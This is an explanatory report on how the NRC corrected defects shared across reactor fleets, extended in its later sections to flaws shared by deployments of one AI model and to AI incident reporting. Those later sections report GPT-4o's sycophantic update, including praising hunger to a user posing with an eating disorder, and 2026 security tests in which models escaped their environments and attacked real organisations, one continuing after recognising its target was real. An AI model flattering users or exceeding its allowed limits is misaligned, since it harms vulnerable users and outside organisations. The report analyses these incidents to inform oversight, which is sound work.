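On the same day as the orders, the NRC sent letters under 50.54(f) requiring licensees to inspect their existing earthquake and flood protection and recalculate both hazards with current data and methods. Power Magazine reported that plants in the central and eastern United States had 18 months to submit their hazard reports and western plants had three years. The NRC then told 33 plants whose new earthquake estimates exceeded their design basis to carry out a seismic PRA, and later set a deadline of December 2019.

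### Dam failures

The NRC also incorporated Issue GI-204, on dams upstream of nuclear plants, into the flood letters. If a dam failed, the flood could disable both the normal and emergency equipment that cools the reactor. NRC staff had proposed the issue in 2010, before Fukushima. They completed a screening analysis in July 2011, and the agency formally accepted GI-204 as a generic issue in February 2012, as Lochbaum recounts.

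Combining the two efforts made engineering sense because a licensee could then study dam failure together with heavy rain and storm surge. But it also tied the dam issue to a much larger programme. By March 2018, only three reactors had completed all the work, the two at South Texas and one at Callaway in Missouri.

The concern behind the issue was sound. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* reports that about two-thirds of US plants found flood hazards beyond those they were originally designed to handle, including some from dam failure. Such a flood would not necessarily cause core damage, since a plant may have spare margin or other ways to cool its fuel.

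### The refusal to require filtered vents

A vent can protect the containment by releasing radioactive gas. A filtered vent typically passes the gas through a tank of water and then a filter, which together trap most of the radioactive particles. Sweden had installed such filters by the late 1980s, and other European countries followed.

In November 2012 the NRC staff recommended filters for BWRs with Mark I and Mark II containments, at roughly $15 million a reactor. They estimated that the cost would exceed the monetary benefits, but argued that their estimates were uncertain and that a filter would add a layer of protection where these containments were weak. The industry replied that spraying water into the containment could trap much of the same material. Water would also be needed to cool the molten core, which could otherwise break through the containment and let gas bypass the filter.

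A simple calculation shows why the filters did poorly on cost. Suppose that a reactor has 25 years left and a core damage frequency of one in 50,000 per year, and that a filter would avert 1 million person-rem in every such accident:

0.00002 × 25 × 1,000,000 = 500 person-rem

At $15 million, the filter would cost $30,000 per person-rem averted, 15 times the NRC's old limit of $2,000. This comparison leaves out the cost of evacuating and cleaning up contaminated land, which was among the most lasting harms at Fukushima. The staff included property damage in their analysis and still could not justify the filters on quantified costs and benefits alone.

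In March 2013 the Commission declined to order filters but asked the staff to study a rule on ways to reduce releases. The Commission ended that work in 2015. The decision was reasonable if the estimated accident frequencies were about right and operators could supply the water. It is harder to defend if several reactors might have accidents at once on a site without power, as happened at Fukushima.

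### The 2019 rule

The NRC turned the orders on portable equipment and pool instruments into a rule, 10 CFR 50.155, to cover future plants as well. The rule, *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* in the eCFR, requires licensees to plan for losing all alternating-current power and, at the same time, normal access to the river, lake or sea that carries away the plant's heat. Licensees must also have guidelines for losing large areas of the plant to fire or explosion. They may change how they meet the rule without NRC approval if they document that they still comply.

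The Commission approved the rule 3–2 in January 2019. The commissioners disagreed mainly about how well licensees had to protect the portable equipment. The staff's 2016 draft would have required licensees to account for the newly calculated earthquake and flood hazards. The final rule requires "reasonable" protection only against natural events as severe as those assumed in the plant's design basis.

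If a plant was designed for a flood of 10 feet (3 metres) and the new calculation gives 14 feet (4.3 metres), the final rule lets the licensee store its portable pumps where they would survive only the smaller flood. The larger flood could then disable both the installed and the portable pumps, which is the kind of common-cause failure that spare equipment is supposed to prevent.

In a letter to a senator published by the NRC, Commissioner Jeff Baran called this "a complete U-turn". He wrote that the Commission had repeatedly and unanimously found the updated standards necessary for adequate protection, and that none of the comments on the proposed rule had questioned the need to protect the equipment from the new hazards. He also warned that many of the old flood estimates were decades old and did not account for climate change. The other dissenter, Stephen Burns, said that the majority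 had in effect dismissed the Commission's own March 2015 decision on flood hazards, according to Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*. The majority replied that internal directions to staff were not a proper way to impose requirements on licensees.

The majority also relied on the 50.54(f) process. As Vietti-Cook records, the NRC could still use it to decide whether a particular plant needed changes to withstand the new hazards. This safeguard suits hazards that differ greatly from site to site. But the NRC must then justify each change plant by plant, whereas the draft rule would have put the duty on every licensee from the start.

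The Commission also removed the proposed requirements on staffing, communications and drills, and some on training. It found no basis to conclude that including them in the rule would substantially increase safety, because guidance under the orders had already addressed them. The NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis* notes that drills are still part of an acceptable way to comply under the guidance. Drills matter because portable pumps are of little use if staff cannot connect them in time, but a licensee can propose another way to comply.

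Removing these provisions cut the estimated cost of the rule. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* (2016) put the industry's one-time cost under the draft at $93.8 million, or about $1.4 million for each of some 65 sites, plus $1.2 million a year. For the final rule, the NRC estimated a one-time cost of $7.2 million, or about $110,000 a site. Neither estimate includes the cost of the orders, which licensees had to pay with or without a rule. The draft's one-time cost would have been small compared with what the industry had already spent on the equipment the draft would have protected.

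### The proposals of 2026

The text of 10 CFR 50.155 had not changed by 10 July 2026, but the NRC has proposed changes to related rules. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC's wider licensing proposal of July 2026, would define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" in the regulations. Draft guidance would set numerical thresholds for telling them apart. The proposal's summary of its main provisions does not mention a change to 50.155.

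The new definitions could still matter, because 50.155 ties the protection of portable equipment to the events assumed in a plant's design. If a new reactor's design basis assumed milder floods, its portable equipment would need less protection. The NRC's draft siting guidance would partly offset this, because parts whose failure would do more harm would have to withstand rarer events. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in an announcement that the proposal removes "unnecessary conservatism" (NRC, 2026). Power Magazine reported that he expected a final version to reach the Commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

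### Speed and value

The NRC acted faster after both accidents than it usually did on generic issues. It issued binding orders 12 months after Fukushima, but took almost seven years after opening Issue 191, on sump strainers, to send PWR licensees the first bulletin about it. Public alarm was one reason for the speed, and the choice of remedy was another. A licensee could buy portable pumps without first working out which flood or earthquake might make them necessary. The hazard studies required detailed calculations for each site, and almost eight years after Fukushima the NRC was still closing the letters that had requested them.

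Some requirements introduced in the rush after Three Mile Island had little value. One item in NUREG-0737 required licensees to install systems to sample highly radioactive coolant and containment air after an accident and analyse the samples within three hours. From 2000 the NRC let licensees remove this requirement from their licences, because other instruments gave operators the information they needed sooner. By contrast, the valve-position indicator was simple and addressed a direct cause of the accident.

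The NRC was more selective after Fukushima than after Three Mile Island, but this did not ensure that it adopted the most useful measures. By then it had the backfit rule and decades of experience with probabilistic risk assessment, and it used them to reject expensive vent filters that its staff wanted. However, the Commission required spent fuel pool instruments without applying the usual backfit test, and it left out protection against larger floods although the estimated cost was modest.

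## What the seven cases have in common, and whether standardization helps

The seven cases involve different equipment, but people often found and corrected the defects in similar ways. The table gives Three Mile Island and Fukushima separate rows because each accident led to its own requirements. A "compulsory action" here is one that an order, rule or licence required, so the column leaves out letters that required only a reply.

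| Case | First warning | How the defect was found | First compulsory action | Interim measure | Date of fix | Did it reopen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam generator tubes | 1975, rupture at Point Beach 1 | Leaks and inspections | Licence limits on damage, already in force | Plugging and sleeving | New licence terms by 2007 | Yes, 1992 |
| Cracking in BWRs | 1965, leak at Dresden 1 | Leaks, then inspections | 1983, inspection orders | Extra inspections, weld overlays | Pipes largely by 2000 | Yes, in core shrouds, 1993 |
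| Vessel embrittlement | 1978, overcooling at Rancho Seco | Operating event and calculations | 1985, rule | Fuel layouts that spare the vessel wall | Limits since 1985, no cure in use | Yes, rule under revision since 2025 |
| Thermo-Lag | 1987, damage at River Bend | Repairs, then fire tests | 1998, orders | Fire watches | Late 1990s onwards | No, but Hemyc also failed |
| Sump strainers | 1979, NRC concern about debris | Research, then clogging at Barsebäck | None new, an existing rule applied | Operator training, other water sources | BWRs by 2001, PWR issue closed 2019 | Yes, 1996 |
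| Vessel heads | 1991, cracked nozzle at Bugey 3 | Inspections and repairs | 2003, order | Visual inspections | New heads or regular tests from 2003 | Yes, new cracks at Davis-Besse, 2010 |
| Three Mile Island | 1977, stuck valve at Davis-Besse | Accident | By 1980, Action Plan items | Staff briefings | Mostly by about 1990 | No |
| Fukushima | 2011, the accident | Accident abroad | 2012, orders | Checks of existing protection | Mostly by the end of 2016 | No, but hazard reviews ran into 2019 |

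### Patterns and exceptions

Most of these defects came to light when something leaked, cracked, clogged or failed a test, and several of the warnings came from abroad. The strainers are the main exception, because NRC staff worried about debris 13 years before it clogged the pumps at Barsebäck. But the staff's analysis did not lead the agency to change existing plants until after that incident.

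In several cases, the usual check measured the wrong thing and gave false reassurance. Examples are the leakage limit at Davis-Besse, the installation checks on Thermo-Lag and the valve light at Three Mile Island. The pattern is persuasive because the equipment was so different. Embrittlement is a partial exception, because licensees who test the steel samples inside a vessel are measuring the property that matters.

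The NRC usually asked licensees to act before it compelled them. It was quickest to compel them after the two accidents, when nobody could dispute the danger. Interim measures often relied on people, and some stayed in place for years.

In half of the rows, damage returned after the NRC had closed an issue or licensees had made a repair. In the strainer and steam generator cases, the NRC had closed the issue based on assumptions that later evidence overturned. In BWRs and at Davis-Besse, cracks appeared in untreated parts or in replacements made of the same alloy.

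### Recognising a defect and repairing it

A long delay can mean that nobody understood the defect or that licensees were slow to repair it, so this section divides the delay into two periods. The recognition period starts with the first warning and ends when the NRC treats the defect as a fleet-wide problem that needs new action. The repair period follows and ends when most of the affected plants have a lasting remedy.

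For vessel heads, most of the delay was in recognising the problem. Ten years passed between the crack at Bugey and the bulletin of August 2001, but the NRC issued a binding order only 18 months after that. After Fukushima, most of the delay was in carrying out the changes. The NRC's task force reported within four months, but licensees needed until the end of 2016 to put most of the equipment in place. The problem with Thermo-Lag took more than five years to recognise and, at the slowest plants, at least another six to repair.

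The NRC took almost 18 years to go from its first concern about PWR strainers to opening Issue 191, then nearly 23 more to close it. BWR licensees had the same basic problem but installed larger strainers about five years after the NRC asked for a permanent solution. They started with stronger evidence, because their strainers had clogged in service, and they finished before research revealed the chemical effects that complicated the work at PWRs.

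Better testing and better reporting between plants shorten the time it takes to recognise a defect, while deadlines and a fix that suits many plants shorten the time it takes to repair it. Interim measures reduce the risk during a long repair, but only once someone has recognised the defect.

The recognition times also make the NRC look slower than it would have seemed at the time. The crack at Bugey stands out now because of what happened at Davis-Besse, but in 1991 it was one of many reports about ageing equipment. A regulator that treated every such report as a fleet-wide danger would spend much of its effort on false alarms.

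### Defects missing from the record

The table can include only defects that someone has found. Suppose a fleet starts up with three defects, which people discover after 5, 15 and 50 years. Someone who studies the record after 40 years sees only the first two and calculates an average recognition time of 10 years, but the true average is more than 23. The record therefore makes recognition look faster than it is, and it doesn't show how many defects remain undiscovered.

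The choice of cases introduces another bias. These seven are among the best known of the NRC's hundreds of generic issues because they were serious, slow or controversial. A defect that engineers noticed early and repaired within a year would have drawn little attention. The table can therefore illustrate how corrections fail, but it can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

### The arguments over standardization

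American plants have had defects in common despite their varied layouts, but those differences often prevent licensees from using the same repair, as with the strainers. In a fleet of identical plants, one set of debris tests could have covered every reactor.

Supporters of standardization argue that it lets engineers analyse a problem once and apply the answer everywhere. In a 1987 policy statement, quoted in its 2026 proposal, the NRC argued that certified standard designs would concentrate resources on particular designs and support common programmes for training, construction and quality assurance. Warnings are also easier to interpret when plants are identical, because a crack in one reactor is direct evidence about the others.

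The argument against it is that one mistake then affects every plant. Suppose that a country has 60 reactors, and that each design has a 10 per cent chance of containing a hidden defect serious enough to shut every reactor of that design. (Both figures are invented.) Compare a single design with six independent designs of ten reactors each:

| | One design | Six designs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of reactors shut | 6 | 6 |
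| Chance of at least one such defect | 10% | 47% |
| Chance that all 60 reactors shut | 10% | 1 in a million |

The standardized fleet has fewer defects to find and repair, but each is far more disruptive. If concentrating engineers on one design reduced the chance of a defect from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, the average number of lost reactors would fall to 3, but the chance of losing them all would still be 1 in 20.

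The table is a better guide to lost electricity than to accidents, because accidents would not normally strike identical reactors at the same time. Standardization can still affect safety indirectly. A regulator may hesitate to close a whole fleet that the country needs for electricity, and the pressure to accept interim measures would be greater than it was for the single plant at Davis-Besse.

### France's shutdowns of 2021 and 2022

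France is a good test of standardization because one company, EDF, runs all its power reactors and built them in standardized series. In autumn 2021, EDF inspected Civaux 1 during its ten-yearly outage and found stress corrosion cracks near welds in the emergency cooling pipes. Civaux 1 is one of four N4 reactors, which were then the largest and newest in the fleet. By the end of the year EDF had shut all four, which provide about a tenth of French nuclear capacity.

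EDF then found the same kind of cracking at Penly 1, which belongs to a different series, the P'4. By May 2022, 12 of France's 56 reactors were shut for corrosion checks or repairs.

French nuclear output fell 23 per cent, from about 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022. Corrosion caused only part of the drop, because EDF also had a heavy programme of planned inspections and maintenance that the pandemic had delayed. EDF's forecasts give a rough idea of how much was due to corrosion. Between January and May 2022, EDF cut its estimate for the year from 330–360 terawatt-hours to 280–300, mainly because of the corrosion. The midpoint fell by 55 terawatt-hours, about two-thirds of the actual drop. That year France became a net importer of electricity for the first time in more than 40 years.

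Both sides of the argument can cite this episode. One discovery led EDF to shut down an entire series of reactors, but standardization also helped limit the search, because EDF and the French regulator concluded that the layout of the pipes was a major cause. They judged the four N4 and 12 P'4 reactors most vulnerable and the other 40 much less so. EDF could then replace suspect pipes across the P'4 series without waiting to find cracks in each reactor. The NRC had found no comparable explanation for the uneven cracking in American BWR pipes.

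The conclusion about pipe layout had limits, too. In early 2023 EDF found a crack up to 23 mm deep in a pipe wall 27 mm thick at Penly 1, in a line it had not considered vulnerable. Workers had repaired that weld during construction, which probably left extra stress in the metal. Two plants built from the same drawings can have different welds, so engineers can use similarity to decide where to look first, but it does not replace inspection.

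French experience supports having a few standardized series rather than one design or dozens. The shutdowns would have been much worse without the 40 less vulnerable reactors, and each series was large enough to make a shared repair worthwhile. But France is only one example, and its single owner could order repairs without negotiating with other companies, which may explain some of the speed.

### The NRC's 2026 proposal

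The United States is considering giving standardization less weight in its rules. The NRC can certify a reactor design once, by rule, so that several companies can build it. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia are the only American reactors to have been licensed, built and put into commercial operation under the part of the regulations that allows this. The licensing rule proposed in July 2026 would therefore mainly affect future reactors.

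The NRC may currently change a certified design on any of seven grounds. The proposal would delete one of them, that the change contributes to "increased standardization". The remaining six include compliance, adequate protection and a substantial safety gain that justifies its cost, so the NRC could still order plants to repair a dangerous defect they share. The NRC argues that plants would remain standardized because a change made on any of those six grounds would apply to every plant using the design.

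The proposal would also drop a test that applies when a licensee asks to depart from a certified design. The NRC must now consider whether the special circumstances outweigh any safety lost through reduced standardization. The NRC approved nearly 200 licence amendments while Vogtle 3 and 4 were under construction, and it never rejected an exemption request solely because of this test. It also found it difficult to judge how any single change affected standardization.

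The NRC has a good case for removing the test, because a test that never changes the outcome is a weak safeguard. But the evidence comes from two neighbouring reactors whose shared operator can easily keep them alike, so it is weak evidence about ten plants with different owners. Each owner might make changes that are harmless on their own but add up, until an analysis done for one plant no longer applies to the rest. The NRC does not expect the differences to become that large, but the proposal would let licensees make more changes to the certified design description without prior approval.

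Another part of the proposal would make shared repairs easier through manufacturing licences, which would let a company build many copies of a reactor in a factory. If the NRC approved a change to the manufacturing licence, plants using that reactor could adopt the change without each applying for an amendment. No company has such a licence yet, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, which also quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh as saying that "the name of the game right now is optionality". His remark suggests that the agency expects more variety among future reactors.

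The standardization changes have attracted little opposition. At a public meeting in January 2025, nobody who spoke objected to the NRC's early ideas for making design changes easier. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports advanced reactors, commented on the wider rule, but standardization is not among the eight topics its president, Greenwald, listed.

Eleven state attorneys general want the NRC to withdraw the whole rule. In *Comments of the Attorneys General of Illinois, California, New Mexico, Washington, Colorado* (2026), they argue that 45 days was too short for public comment and that the rule would give licensees too much oversight responsibility. Their objection to its quality assurance provisions is the most relevant to shared defects. Once the first plant of a design had operated, later plants of that design could use a simpler quality assurance programme, and the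 NRC might stop inspecting their suppliers. The attorneys general call this "first approved, all approved" and cite a 2022 report on counterfeit parts by the NRC's Inspector General, which found that three of the four licensees sampled did not track such parts in their systems for correcting faults. The objection is sound, because approval of the first plant cannot show that a supplier's later parts will be genuine or well made.

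In November 2024, before the executive order behind the present proposal, the Commission approved dropping the standardization test for licensees' requests in an earlier draft rule. NRC staff sent the present proposal to the Commission on 11 February 2026, and the Commission gave its decision on 6 May, according to the NRC. Public comment closed on 31 August. The NRC then planned to publish a final rule on 26 February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The licensing rule was still a proposal in October, when the agency finalized a separate rule, on data from government demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes that rule as the first major change to reactor regulations under the order.

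## Flaws shared by deployments of one AI model

The text a large language model generates depends on billions of numbers called weights, which its developer sets during training. One fixed set of weights is a model version, and each use of it in a product or organisation is a deployment. Every deployment of a version runs an exact copy of the same weights, so it has whatever flaws they contain. Two reactors built from the same drawings, by contrast, can have different welds.

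### What deployments share and where they differ

A developer usually keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers send text to them. The same version might answer a bank's customers, summarise hospital notes and write software. Its answers vary partly by chance, because the software normally picks each word at random from the likelier ones. Deployments also differ in four ways:

- **Instructions:** text that the developer or customer places ahead of the user's message, called a system prompt.
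- **Tools:** access to web search, files, email or other software, which lets the model act as well as write.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training on chosen examples, which produces a new set of weights descended from the old one.
- **Filters:** separate programs, often called classifiers, that check requests and answers and block some of them.

A flaw can therefore affect one product or many, depending on where it lies:

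| Location of the flaw | Example | What it affects | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model agrees with users too readily | Every deployment of that version | The model's developer |
| Shared safeguard | A filter misses a type of dangerous request | Every deployment behind that filter, even with different models | Whoever runs the filter |
| Shared evaluation practice | Several developers use the same faulty test | Every model tested that way | The testers and developers |
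| Single deployment | A company gives its chatbot access to files it does not need | That deployment only | That company |

Engineers can look for the source of a flaw by changing one part of the deployment at a time. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, and the same model version still gives it without the chatbot's instructions, the fault is probably in the weights and other customers need a warning. But the absence of a problem in other deployments is only weak evidence that the weights are sound. For example, a tendency to send reckless emails will not show up in a deployment that has no access to email.

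### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In early papers, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) and Creel and Hellman (2022) raised the concern that employers using the same system might all reject the same applicants.

Copies of one model are poor checks on each other. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often copies of a model got the same forecasting questions wrong. Across four model families, the average correlation between their errors was 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

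10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

Ten copies of the model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. In a simulated prediction market, ten copies together were right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for one copy alone. The difference is within the margin of error, so the nine extra copies brought no visible benefit.

Different models also share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. They looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly, and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer:

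| Set of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher if the models came from the same company and 8 points higher if they had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

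Random guessing is a weak comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and unrelated people would often choose the same ones. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that estimated excess agreement can virtually disappear if the analyst chooses a different baseline or different models and questions. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for monoculture. The problem matters less to a company that wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, because the check fails if both give the same wrong answer, whether they learned it from the same data or the question was hard.

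*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions. The measure inflates these figures because it subtracts the outcome from each forecast. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

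Tests of software avoid this problem, because a program either passes or fails. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment on whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), they compared 48 versions from five AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and found substantial shared failures. Nogueira and colleagues tested 12 models on 224 problems and found that letting five programs vote achieved less than half of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed.

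Shared errors can also distort evaluations. Developers often use one model to grade another, and Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overrates models less accurate than itself because it marks their shared mistakes as correct. In their hiring simulation, 20 employers each chose a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 per cent if each employer had chosen applicants independently at random. Employers should agree that some applicants are unsuitable, but using different models did not make their decisions independent.

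Buying from several providers probably still helps, though less than would be expected from the number of providers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how similarly the models behave and checking that measure against actual failures.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to an earlier OpenAI post copied on Longterm Wiki.

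During training, software scores a model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes that the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

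The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the launch process included no test for sycophancy, and a trial that measures whether users are pleased is a poor way to detect flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

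Users soon complained about ChatGPT's tone (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT praised hunger (*The User Is Always… a Genius!*).

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flawed version was in use for about five days. OpenAI could act this fast because it ran the copies itself and still had the older version.

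OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for stopping a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, let some users volunteer to try updates early, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations. These changes address the mistakes it described, but OpenAI did not say how much unease among testers would stop a launch.

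### The shared test environment of 2026

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The defect was in shared test arrangements rather than in any one model. According to *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* in The Indian Express, all four had used Irregular, an Israeli firm with about 45 employees.

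The tests measured whether models could break into a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. In one scenario, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real company. The models mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise.

| Developer | Real targets disclosed | How it found out | Public disclosure |
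|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 organisations | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | 1 website | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | 1 company | Irregular told it in late July | Early August |
| Google | 3 companies | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |

The targets may overlap, because Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* states that different models went after the same real domain.

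The search began after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) describes that event as separate from the Irregular tests. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a model had entered real systems in six of them, the earliest in April. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July and told Irregular on 27 July. The two affected organisations it could contact had noticed nothing, so the problem had gone undetected for about three months.

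Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, which helps explain why nobody noticed sooner. At a rate of one in 10,000, a developer with 5,000 runs would have about a 39 per cent chance of having at least one such incident in its records. If four developers pooled 20,000 runs, the chance would rise to 86 per cent, but someone would still have to recognise the incident.

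The developers learned of the problem within days of each other, but the public heard about it one company at a time. On 7 August Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google already knew about its own incidents but had decided they did not require public disclosure (The Irish Times, 2026, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*). Irregular did not confirm until 18 September that all four companies' disclosures concerned the same issue (The Business Times, *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*). By then Irregular said it had fixed the fault and that the affected parties knew. The delay may therefore not have left anyone exposed to the fault, but it kept outsiders from seeing how many developers it had affected.

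Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the events mainly show how developers manage a supplier, not four models escaping control. This is right about the cause, but a faulty test can also expose a flaw in a model's weights, and the models behaved differently once they reached real systems. Anthropic's oldest model in the incidents, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer internal model stopped when it recognised a real target, and Google says its model stopped in all three of its cases. Anthropic cautions that these were not controlled comparisons. However, the Associated Press reports in *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) that in a separate UK government test, Anthropic found it "very difficult" to turn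 Mythos 5 away from an attack.

The accounts still conflict, as Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario and Anthropic describes three. In November Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, but he had disclosed few technical details, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Irregular made the mistake once or several times.

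Correcting Irregular's tests left open the wider question of how to test such models safely. In a July evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access without clearly telling them how they could use it, and found 19 events in which they went beyond the test's limits. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three more events in October, during evaluations involving another firm, Trajectory Labs.

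### Copies that are hard to withdraw

A developer can replace a flawed model quickly only where it controls both the weights and the choice of version. Many business customers ask for a fixed, or "pinned", version because an update could change how their products behave. When the developer corrects its default model, these customers stay on the old version. The developer can shut that version down, but products that depend on it may stop working or switch to a replacement that nobody has tested for the job. Giving customers time to test the replacement keeps the flawed version in use longer.

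A fine-tuned copy takes more work to correct because its weights differ from the original's. The customer usually has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected version and test the result. Fine-tuning may have removed the original flaw, but that is not a safe assumption. As an example of how much a related model can retain, Kim and colleagues report that when Meta's Llama 3.2 vision model and an earlier text model both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same answer 97 per cent of the time. This is consistent with the vision model having been built from Meta's text models.

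A flawed model is hardest to withdraw once people have downloaded its weights. Anyone who has the weights can copy, modify and run them on their own computers. The developer can release a corrected version and warn users, but it can't delete the old copies and may not know who has them. Even a legally required recall would miss copies that nobody can find. Filters on the developer's servers don't protect these copies, so each operator has to add its own. Publishing the weights lets outside researchers look for flaws and lets users fix them without waiting for the developer, but only users who know about a flaw can fix it.

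## Applying the nuclear correction process to AI models

The European Union can demand information about a flawed AI model and, in extreme cases, have it withdrawn from the market. California and New York have passed laws on reporting serious incidents. These laws cover parts of what the NRC does about a shared defect. The table pairs each step of the nuclear process with its nearest AI equivalent.

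| Step | Nuclear instrument | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Report a defect | Licensee and supplier reports | EU and state incident reports |
| Screen for a shared cause | NRC screening panel | Independent incident databases |
| Rank it | Ratio of cost to dose averted | No agreed method |
| Notify every user | Information notice, generic letter | Developers' own announcements |
| Demand information | 50.54(f) letter | EU request for information |
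| Restrict use meanwhile | Compensatory measures, orders | EU power over mitigation and withdrawal |
| Repair | Licensee's modification | Developer's new version or filter |
| Verify | NRC inspection | EU evaluations, outside testers |

Researchers have often compared AI with nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so and sorted them into four areas, including domestic safety regulation. Critics object that AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, is harder to detect and develops less predictably. Hatz replies that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, because of the potential for catastrophe. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through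 an incident regime*, models specific duties and powers partly on the NRC's.

### Reporting a defect

A nuclear supplier must report a defect that could create a substantial hazard, even if it has harmed nobody. AI laws mostly wait for harm. As Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, explain, the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to any of the following:

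- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems will require companies to report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must already report incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

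California's SB 53 gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most parts of its definition also require harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues report that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts the same definition. The models that entered real computer systems during the 2026 security tests injured nobody, so these incidents would probably not have counted under either state's law.

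Ortega proposes a broader trigger for reporting. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a case for why it does not threaten national security, and would later report within 24 hours any event that weakened a claim in that case. The NRC also requires reports of events that caused no harm. In 2024, for example, the Millstone plant in Connecticut reported that a secondary containment had been out of service for eight hours, although no accident was expected. Ortega concedes that companies would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible and suggests that an agency review each case first.

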